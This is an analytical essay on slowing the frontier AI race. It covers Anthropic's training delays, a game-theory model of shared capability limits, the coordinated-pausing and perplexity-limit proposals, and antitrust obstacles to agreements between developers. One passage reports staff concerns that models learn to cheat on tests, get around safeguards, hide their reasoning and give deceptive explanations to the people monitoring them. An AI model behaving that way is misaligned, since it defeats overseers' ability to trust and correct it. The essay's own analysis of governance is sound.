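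Anthropic also began waiting 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on making later models more capable, with safety work exempt. This slows the company fairly little. Even if the new model doubled the speed of research, the wait would set Anthropic back by two weeks' progress at the old speed, which it could make up in one week at the new speed. A single model probably speeds up research by much less, since METR's doubling took a year.

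Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei describing two more measures as "costly delays to both commercial release and internal deployment". Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the filters that detect misuse, and it limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

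The blog Tech Trenches questions how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the training delay had happened. Outsiders had not seen the November date and will not see training start. The delay was also not entirely news. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported that the prospectus listed it among the risks to the company's growth. The blog concedes that this disclosure makes the delay more believable, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk.

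The blog's better objection is that Anthropic still delivered the products customers were buying on time. It released Opus 5.5 on September 22, ten days after Amodei first called for the industry to slow down, and updated Fable and Mythos ten days before its shares began trading. According to Dagens PS, the company said its call for a slower pace concerned future models able to automate AI research completely. That position is consistent, and it also exempts the models that currently bring in revenue. Most of the cost of postponing training will come in 2027, when the next model is late.

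Competitors kept releasing models. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18 and said the last one ranked first on an index of coding agents.

The 15.9% rise in Anthropic's shares on the day of the announcement is poor evidence that investors don't mind restraint. Investors could have read about the training delay in the prospectus a month earlier, so the price should already have reflected it. MSCI was also adding the stock to its global indexes at the close that day, which forces funds that follow those indexes to buy. And the shares had been trading for only 11 days, during which the company's value had fallen from $2 trillion to about $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News, so large daily moves were to be expected.

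Restraint may bring a developer benefits that the calculation leaves out. Amodei says many recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that competitors become more interested in the practice when those recruits tell them this. Mowshowitz suspects some candidates give this reason because they think it will help them get hired. Still, a company can lose staff by going too fast. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September because he thought it and OpenAI were racing irresponsibly, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

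Anthropic said it waited for security and alignment reasons, and nothing suggests that it was trying to stay below a government trigger. The episode shows that a developer will accept a delay of some weeks without other developers doing the same. It would probably have to wait much longer to stay below a fixed limit, because the limit would not rise as competitors improved.

### The case against slowing, and doubts inside the companies

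Some people in government and industry reject slowing down. Axios quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. This is a strong argument against stopping indefinitely but a weaker one against a delay of weeks, because by Amodei's figures the United States could wait six weeks and still be months ahead. The competitors most likely to overtake Anthropic in that time are American.

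Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September that the industry had no need to slow down as a whole, noting that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His example suggests each company can decide for itself when to wait. But Meta has advertising revenue to support it during a delay, while Anthropic gets nearly all its revenue from AI. Postponing a launch is also cheaper than postponing training.

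Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI are less confident that their companies will wait when they should. On November 24 Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that staff at both companies doubted whether unreleased models could be released safely. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarizes two of their concerns. One is that models rewarded for passing tests can learn to cheat on them and get around safeguards. The other is that the most advanced internal models increasingly conceal their reasoning and reportedly give deceptive explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them.

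Some of the sources thought developers could fix these problems, while others wanted training to stop. Some feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. The sources are anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter, so it is hard to know whether these views are widespread. But OpenAI had already shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, which makes the technical concerns easier to believe.

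OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*, Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and a spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

If a model is too dangerous to sell, its developer loses the sales whatever the government does, so keeping its publicly visible capability below the level that triggers intervention costs nothing more. The developer has little commercial reason to release the model, but a strong commercial reason to keep using it and to train the next one.

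## Under what conditions would a shared limit hold?

If all the frontier developers held back together, none would lose customers to a stronger competitor. But each would have a new reason to exceed the limit, because a company that quietly did so would be the only one with the better model. A shared limit can last only if every member expects to lose more than it would gain by breaking it.

### What a breach has to cost

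Economists have mostly studied this problem among companies that agree to keep prices high. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, showed that such companies can cooperate without a court to enforce their agreement. They must keep competing in the same market, care enough about future profits, and expect the others to stop cooperating if one breaks the agreement.

Suppose an AI developer earns a profit of c each month while every developer keeps to the limit. If it secretly exceeds the limit, it earns a larger monthly profit, d, until the others find out after L months and the agreement collapses for good. From then on it earns p each month, which is less than c because everyone is racing again. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is what $1 next month is worth to the developer today.

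A company that always keeps the limit earns c every month, which is worth c / (1 − δ) today. A company that breaks it earns d for L months and p afterwards, which is worth

[d(1 − δ^L) + pδ^L] / (1 − δ).

Keeping the limit pays at least as well when c ≥ d − δ^L(d − p), which rearranges to

δ^L ≥ (d − c) / (d − p).

The top of the fraction is the extra profit the company makes each month until the others notice. The bottom is how far its monthly profit falls when they do.

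Suppose Northgate earns $10 million a month under the limit, would earn $14 million by secretly exceeding it, and would earn $6 million after a collapse. The fraction is (14 − 10) / (14 − 6) = 0.50. If the others notice after one month, Northgate keeps the limit as long as δ is at least 0.50. If they take six months, δ^6 must be at least 0.50, so δ must be at least about 0.89.

Both figures look easy to meet, since a company that discounts future profits by about 10% a year has a monthly δ of roughly 0.99. But δ also has to account for the chance that the agreement will end. The government might intervene anyway, or an open-weight developer a few months behind might catch up and make the limit pointless. If Northgate sees a 10% chance of this each month, its δ falls to about 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.89, which with six-month detection is close to the point where it would cheat. With one-month detection,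 it would keep the limit even if that chance were nearly 50%.

The other companies must also be willing to let the agreement collapse after a breach. They would still earn more by repairing the agreement than by racing, and a company that expects them to forgive it has less to fear from breaking the limit. But never forgiving is dangerous when the evidence is unclear, because a false alarm would end an agreement that everyone was keeping.

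### Lasting leads and unequal members

The calculation assumes that a company returns to an even race after breaking the limit. But six months of research with a secret, stronger model could leave an AI company well ahead when the others find out. If that lead let Northgate earn $11 million a month after the collapse, the fraction would be (14 − 10) / (14 − 11) = 1.33. Since δ^L cannot exceed 1, Northgate would break the limit however patient it was and however quickly the others noticed.

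The same happens whenever p is at least as large as c. Monitoring alone can't fix this. Someone would have to take away the company's gains, for instance by fining it or forbidding it to use the model, which competitors can't easily do to each other.

It is uncertain how often a breach would win such a lead. So far the leading American developers have usually stayed within a few months of one another, which suggests that leads fade. They may fade more slowly as AI does more of the research.

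A shared limit is harder to maintain with more developers. Suppose the number of developers doubles, so that Northgate's monthly profit is only $5 million under the limit and $3 million after a collapse. It could still gain $4 million by cheating, because it would draw customers from all the others. The fraction rises to (9 − 5) / (9 − 3) = 0.67, and there are twice as many companies to watch.

Differences between the members may matter more than their number. A developer with the best models has less to lose from an open race. If Northgate would earn $9 million a month after a collapse instead of $6 million, the fraction would be 0.80, and if it would earn more than $10 million, it would have no reason to join. A weaker competitor can sign more readily, because a fixed limit doesn't constrain it until its own models reach that level, and it can use the time to catch up. The limit therefore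 has to be acceptable to the leading developer.

### When the members share a threat

If developers adopted a limit to avoid government intervention, its collapse would reduce their profits more than a return to racing alone would, because officials would probably step in too. If this reduced Northgate's profit after a collapse to $2 million a month, the fraction would fall to 4/12 = 0.33, and with six-month detection δ would need to be only about 0.83.

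A shared threat can support an agreement, but it also tempts each member to rely on the others' restraint. Glazer and McMillan (1992), in *Pricing by the Firm Under Regulatory Threat*, modeled companies that charge less than they could because high prices might bring regulation. Averting regulation benefits every company in the industry, including one that keeps its own prices high. Similarly, a developer that keeps training stronger models benefits when its competitors hold back, unless officials single it out.

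In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) model how much an industry has to give up to prevent a law. Voters who want a law against pollution must pay to organize and lobby for it. Companies can prevent the law by voluntarily cutting pollution until a campaign is no longer worth its cost. For example, if voters value a law's full benefits at $60 million and a campaign would cost them $20 million, companies need to provide only a little over $40 million of those benefits. Voters would then gain less than $20 million from the law, so they would not campaign for it.

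The paper also reports evidence for this from toxic chemical releases in American states. Companies cut releases faster in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, presumably because the threat of regulation was greater there. Heading off regulation this way doesn't necessarily make the public worse off, because people get most of the benefit of regulation without paying to campaign for it.

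How much AI developers must hold back depends on how hard it is for the government to intervene. A new statute takes months and many votes, but the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models with a single letter. When intervention is that easy, developers have to give officials almost everything they want. But officials who fear falling behind China may see a serious downside to any restriction, and would then accept less restraint from developers.

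In the model, companies that want only to forestall a law will limit capability just enough to keep officials from intervening, which may not be enough to make AI safe. If officials judge AI models by what they can see, the least restrictive agreement that satisfies them limits visible capability and leaves models inside the laboratories unrestricted.

### Chemical companies and nuclear operators

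American chemical companies tried to restore public trust by regulating themselves after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Their trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989 and required every member to commit to its codes, which covered areas such as pollution and emergency planning. For years, members reported on their own progress, with no outside inspections or real penalties.

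*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) followed more than 3,000 chemical facilities between 1987 and 1996 and found that members of Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation program, improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. Companies with worse records were also more likely to join, so some may have done so to benefit from the program's reputation.

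That makes a simple comparison between members and non-members misleading, since dirtier companies might have improved slowly anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, which covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the program. The correction relies on assumptions about why companies joined, but both studies suggest that the program didn't reduce pollution. The association later required members to get outside certification.

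In the model's terms, a chemical company lost very little by ignoring the codes, because other companies rarely found out and had no way to penalize it if they did.

The American nuclear industry did better. It founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, the year of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Rees (1994) explains in *Hostages of Each Other* that operators had come to believe a serious accident at any plant could put them all out of business. INPO sends teams to inspect and grade every plant. It keeps the grades from the public but reads them out at a meeting of the chief executives, so the head of a badly run company has to face the others. The industry's mutual insurer also takes the grades into account.

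Even INPO needed help from the government. It criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then sent the owner's board a damning assessment, and the company's two top executives soon left. INPO had the expertise to judge the plant, but the owner acted on its criticism only after the regulator had shown that it would intervene.

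Nuclear safety improved in the following decades, but INPO's contribution is hard to separate from that of the commission, which tightened its own rules over the same period. Coordination is also harder for AI developers than it was for nuclear operators. Most nuclear operators of the time were regional monopolies, so a company that cut corners took no customers from a careful one. Frontier developers sell to the same customers and have far more to gain from breaking a shared limit.

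### A pause that one failed test would start

Alaga and Schuett, of the British research organization Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed an early plan for a shared limit in AI in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). Developers would test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop training it and similar models, and would keep them off the market. Other developers would learn of the failure and stop work on similar models too. They would all resume only after those who discovered the capability had analyzed it and put adequate safeguards in place.

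The plan makes it easier for a developer to report a danger honestly, because its competitors have to stop work too. But it may also tempt developers to avoid finding the danger, since the whole industry would have reason to prefer easy tests if one failure stops everyone.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a coordinated pause. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or sign an agreement to do so. They could all hire the same auditor, which would test their models and notify the other developers when a model failed. Or the law could require both the tests and the pause. The voluntary version has no monitoring or enforcement by default and relies on goodwill, much as Responsible Care did. A common auditor would speed up detection, provided it saw every model early enough, and Alaga and Schuett suggest that using a third party could also ease some antitrust problems.

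The paper does not specify how dangerous a capability must be to trigger a pause or how alike two models must be to count as "similar". Without those definitions, no one could tell whether a developer had broken the agreement. For example, if Northgate's model fails a hacking test and a competitor's model is half the size but trained on the same kind of data, the two companies could disagree about whether the competitor must stop.

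It advises developers to keep the cost of a pause down by planning other uses for their chips, not promising release dates, and not releasing open-weight frontier models, which they could not withdraw. In the model, following this advice raises c, the profit from keeping the agreement.

### From an open letter to limits in law

The idea gained support inside frontier developers in July 2026, when more than 1,000 of their employees signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed for pacing. The letter set no limit. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes OpenAI's company response that the world will need to slow AI "at some point in the future".

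Two months later, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the time had come. He wrote that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and he feared that within six to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed that companies accept embedded evaluators, whom he compared to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. He also proposed that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", and that governments seek an understanding with authoritarian states.

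Evaluators would help people notice a breach sooner. An agreement among developers would mean each gives up less by keeping the limit, since its competitors would keep it too. But Amodei gave no figure for an acceptable rate of progress, and evaluators can't check compliance until someone defines the limit.

Amodei (2026) was more specific in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a federal law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would also slow development. The law would let the government block the release of a dangerous model and stop a company from training it or using it internally. Amodei wanted a well-defined administrative process for these decisions, so that officials couldn't make them arbitrarily or in secret.

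The power to take a model out of use would matter most where breaching the limit would give a company a lasting lead. A company that secretly built a stronger model couldn't count on higher earnings if officials could withdraw it. Officials would still have to judge which models are too dangerous. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports giving them this power but thinks contested judgments are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle them.

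The same law would impose a waiting period before a company could use a significantly stronger model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend. Such a rule would directly limit the research advantage a developer gets from its own model. But any violation would happen entirely inside the company, where customers couldn't notice it.

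Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and his colleagues used their model of AI progress to estimate the effects. Their two milestones were the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
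| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians of very wide distributions, and the first row generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement to an AI model. Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait for itself as an experiment. In the same forecasting model, Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days if the rest of its research continues, though Lifland thinks that estimate is slightly too low. Postponing a visible training run can therefore delay dangerous capabilities by much less time than the postponement lasts.

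Lifland also thinks the plan has too few members. He expects making advanced AI safe to take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China will last. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. If Lifland is right about the time required, even a limit that every American company kept would break down when Chinese developers caught up.

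### A limit on perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed something closer to a numerical limit on November 22. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage and, at each point, gives every possible next token a probability. Its score depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

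log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [ln P₁ + ln P₂ + … + ln P_N]

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Here N is the number of tokens in the passage, and P₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, based on the preceding text. If the model gives the tokens in a four-token passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the log-perplexity is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69 + 1.39) / 4 = 1.04, and the perplexity is e^1.04, or about 2.8. On average, the model's uncertainty is equivalent to a choice between about 2.8 equally likely tokens. A model that gave every actual token a probability of 1 would have a log-perplexity of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

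Pachocki published the scores of OpenAI's models on company code they had not trained on. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. At about 0.76, OpenAI's models began solving open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects more such surprises between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be.

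These small differences add up over a long text. Assuming natural logarithms, GPT-4 typically gave the right token a probability of about 40% (e^−0.91 = 0.40). A score of 0.70 would correspond to 50%.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Manheim, 2026) quotes the central passage, under which developers would commit not to cross limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitoring of chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He wants a first limit, followed by others as monitoring improves.

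Perplexity has a clear advantage as the measure for a shared limit because it falls during pretraining, before a company has a product to sell. Developers could see the limit coming and stop. It is also less tied to particular tasks than a hacking test, so it may give some warning of abilities nobody has thought to test for.

But perplexity covers only part of what makes a model capable. Pachocki himself acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity, according to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. OpenAI's published perplexity scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Apart from one larger model, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from training after the pretraining stage. A limit set just below GPT-4's perplexity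 would have allowed most of that progress.

This gap would make the limit easier to keep, since members could go on improving their products without breaking it, but also less useful. "Other measurements" might close the gap, though Pachocki has not specified them. Members would also have to agree on a common way to measure perplexity, because their models divide text into tokens differently.

Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Manheim, objected that developers who stop at a fixed level but continue their research will keep finding better ways to train. A stronger model then becomes cheaper to build every month, so the reward for breaking the limit grows. He would rather limit the computing power that companies devote to AI research, or make them wait before using new models in that research. He also thinks developers are unlikely to find strong evidence soon that it is safe to continue. The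 first limit might then have no foreseeable end, and participating developers would be tempted to declare the milestone met.

### What developers have actually agreed

The leading developers have publicly agreed on much less than these proposals ask for. According to Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* (2026), Altman endorsed pacing in September and promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI, matching Anthropic's commitment. Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out.

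Altman notes that developers agreed under the White House Accord to establish safety standards, and he thinks discussing perplexity could help them do so. But the Accord sets no limit on capability.

So far, only one company backs Pachocki's common limits. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no sign that any other developer had agreed to them. Several OpenAI employees told critics that they weren't making a specific proposal. Anthropic has said it prefers tests of particular capabilities, though Mowshowitz complains that the company has not named an alternative measure.

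OpenAI showed competitors how far its pretraining has progressed by publishing its scores. Giving up that secrecy is some evidence of sincerity, and if other developers did the same, each could better estimate what it would lose by keeping a limit. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that no comparable figures from other laboratories are available.

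On the day Anthropic announced its 14-day wait and postponed training run, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). The two companies are therefore recommending different limits, and neither has committed to the other's.

### Proposals that bring the government in

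All these proposals would give outsiders more information about unreleased models, and most include a request for government help. Amodei goes furthest. UA.News quotes him as saying the only way to ensure widespread compliance is "to enshrine it in law". A developer that hides its capability is trying to avoid the powers he wants officials to have.

A company might still support regulation for selfish reasons, for example to replace sudden export orders with rules it can plan around, or to get a weak law passed before Congress writes a strong one. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), a critic of technology companies, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but is suspicious of Anthropic's position, pointing out that the company is currently winning the race and questioning whether the industry should police itself.

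Some of what Amodei asks for doesn't fit the theory that he wants a weak law. As Mowshowitz reports, he opposes a federal law that would stop states from going further in most areas. He also says complying with a new law should not protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. An industry that wanted to do just enough to escape regulation would normally ask for both the limit on states and the protection from lawsuits.

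Even a voluntary limit could help officials intervene. If the leading developers publicly agreed that no one should build a model with a log-perplexity below 0.70 until monitoring improved, they would have told the government at what level they consider a model too dangerous to build. Officials who had kept their own threshold secret could adopt that one, and a company that crossed it would find it hard to argue that the officials had chosen the wrong number.

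## Would an agreement between developers be lawful?

Developers could strengthen a shared limit by writing down its terms, monitoring one another and penalizing breaches. But each step would also help a plaintiff prove in an American court that the developers had made an illegal agreement. Felstead (2026) calls this problem the "real quagmire" in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

### What the Sherman Act forbids

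Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Two competitors might violate it by agreeing to withhold their products, but a company that withholds a product on its own does not.

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering the companies' reasons. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as examples.

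A joint promise to withhold better models resembles a limit on output. Suppose Northgate and its main competitor could each sell a model that exploits 80 of the 100 software flaws and repairs them equally well. If they agree to sell nothing that scores above 50, customers get a worse product and neither company risks losing them to a better model from the other. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a limit on the quality or pace of production as an output restriction, even if the number of subscriptions doesn't change.

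It isn't certain whether an agreement between developers would be lawful. Courts sometimes decline to condemn an agreement outright because they have little experience with its type, or because the product couldn't exist without some cooperation, as when sports teams agree on rules. Developers could argue that courts have little experience with agreements like theirs. They would struggle to argue that their product requires cooperation, since they already sell models without agreeing on how capable those models should be.

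The Justice Department can bring criminal or civil cases, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring civil ones, and state attorneys general and customers can also sue. Customers who win receive three times their losses. Suppose Northgate and three competitors have 20 million paying subscribers between them, and a court finds that an illegal six-month pause made each subscription worth $2 a month less. The loss would be 20 million × $2 × 6 = $240 million, so the companies would owe $720 million, and the subscribers could collect all of it from any one of them.

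### Why safety is a weak defense

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to poor work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this defense "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court didn't need to decide whether cheap engineering was dangerous, because in its view Congress had already chosen competition, and an industry that wanted an exception had to ask Congress for one.

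If a court followed this reasoning, developers couldn't defend a pause by arguing that racing is dangerous. They would have to argue that the pause helped competition, for instance because businesses wouldn't buy AI agents at all without some assurance of safety.

Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who aren't party to any transaction. Harm to outsiders does little to distinguish AI from engineering, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer. The scale of the harm is a better argument, but a developer might spend years in court before learning whether a judge accepts it.

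### Four arrangements

Sharing test results carries the least legal risk of these arrangements, provided the results concern models' weaknesses rather than their capabilities. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC stated that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that similar reasoning could cover weaknesses in models, incident reports and defensive techniques, but not necessarily discussions of capabilities or release dates. Northgate can therefore warn a competitor about a jailbreak fairly safely. If it adds that its next model scores 80 and will launch in March, the competitor learns how much time it has, and both companies might slow down without promising to.

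Sharing can also harm companies outside the group. *The “Safety” Cartel*, from the newsletter AI Central, cites an argument that Project Glasswing could violate section 1. Under the project, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model their competitors couldn't buy, and the partners exchange security information.

A common safety standard is somewhat riskier. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees rule-of-reason treatment for organizations that develop standards, but not for the companies taking part. A minimum set of tests still lets developers compete on safety by doing more, so agreeing on one is less risky than agreeing that nobody will exceed it. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence*, European carmakers were fined about $1 billion for a similar agreement not to go beyond the legal requirements,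 made after they had worked together on emissions technology.

A joint pause triggered by a failed test is riskier still, though the risk depends on its form. Felstead examines the four versions that Alaga and Schuett proposed. A company that pauses alone under public pressure has made no agreement. A contract to pause together could be illegal per se. An arrangement in which each developer signs separately with the same auditor is easier to defend, especially if the tests leave the auditor no discretion, but one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market. A pause required by law would not violate antitrust law.

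A joint decision to hide capability from officials would be the hardest to defend. If the developers also kept their better models off the market, they would be restricting output, and they couldn't easily claim a safety purpose for something they had concealed from the officials responsible for public safety. If they hid only information, they would still have to contend with *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), in which the Supreme Court ruled against dentists who had jointly refused to send x-rays to insurers. The dentists said insurers might misread the x-rays and refuse to pay for necessary treatment. The Court, citing the engineers' case, did not accept that competitors could decide together what information their customers should have.

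Developers that deceive officials together may also be committing a crime under a separate federal law against conspiracies to defraud the United States. The law covers agreements to obstruct a government function by dishonest means, even if nobody loses money. Developers that had no duty to speak and merely kept quiet would have a better defense than developers that agreed on a misleading answer.

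### How serious the risk is

Some people who have enforced antitrust law think developers exaggerate the risk. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition. According to Clubic, he thinks the doctrine of ancillary restraints protects such agreements. Under that doctrine, courts apply the rule of reason to a restriction that is reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project. For instance, Northgate and a competitor might build a shared testing center and agree not to release a model while the center is testing it.

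Jonathan Kanter, who once ran the same division, says genuine collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said in September that his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Lehane said the company didn't need a waiver to talk about it.

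Other specialists are more worried. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, told Clubic that the developers had put themselves in a difficult position by talking about slowing down. Competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, whatever the motive. Bergmayer thinks the companies could instead have proposed joint safety procedures that slowed releases only as a side effect. Roger Alford, another former official of the antitrust division, says a court might see an agreement not to improve products.

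Kanter and Lehane mostly defend joint safety work, while Bergmayer and Alford worry about a joint slowdown, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Only Lawrence's argument clearly covers both. That argument is plausible for a short delay tied to a shared test, but it would be hard to extend to a fixed ceiling on capability that isn't part of a joint project.

Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed a proposed class action in California on September 18, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026). They allege that the companies agreed to slow down when Amodei published his essay on September 12 and the leaders of the other three responded in agreement the same day. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

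The evidence of an agreement looks thin. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs need more than similar behavior by competitors, and these companies kept releasing models after September 12. But the Court has found a conspiracy without a direct promise. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight as recipients and asked them to impose the same restrictions. Each knew that the others had received the request, and they complied. A public essay that asks competitors to slow down works in a similar way, so the developers would be at greater legal risk if they had slowed down together.

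### Ways to reduce the risk

Developers could ask the agencies for guidance in advance. The Justice Department can issue a business review letter, which states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement, and the FTC can give an advisory opinion. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and opened an inquiry into replacements in February 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described that work as still under way in July.

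In September Stanley Woodward, who oversees the antitrust division, said that anyone at a frontier developer who had a concern "would get a meeting". As of early December, neither agency appeared to have published a letter or guidelines approving a joint pause. The Justice Department announced AI guidance on December 3, but STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) describes it as advice to prosecutors on judging a company's internal controls.

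Guidance would reassure developers about federal enforcement and might persuade a court, but it can't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. Any market-share limit in the guidance could also exclude the companies that most need protection. AI Central notes that one group asked the agencies to protect research collaborations below a 25% market share, which the leading developers together would probably exceed.

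Congress could remove more of the risk with an exemption. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that companies approached Congress and regulators about a much broader exemption for a coordinated slowdown. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense policy bill earlier in the year. No exemption appears to have become law.

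FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal view in September, said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption are seeking barriers against new competitors, and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and argues that developers can hold safety talks without an exemption. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules under an antitrust waiver. Cohere competes with those companies, but his worry is reasonable because a limit set by the leading developers could protect their lead.

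Antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also mostly rejected an exemption, though many wanted guidance. One expert thought the survey's option of relying on existing law invited agencies to weigh safety against competition, which the engineers' case arguably forbids. The survey is small and comes from a business lobby, but its respondents were chosen from across the political spectrum.

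Developers could also rely on a government-led agreement. Under the White House Accord, they agreed to meet regularly and establish safety standards, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). That gives them a legitimate reason to talk, but informal approval from officials doesn't make an illegal agreement lawful. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) that oil companies couldn't excuse price-fixing by showing that government employees knew about it and tacitly approved it.

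A formal agreement under the Defense Production Act would offer more protection. The Act, which the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic, lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives members a defense against antitrust suits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Officials would first have to find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose, and it is uncertain whether slowing AI would qualify as national defense.

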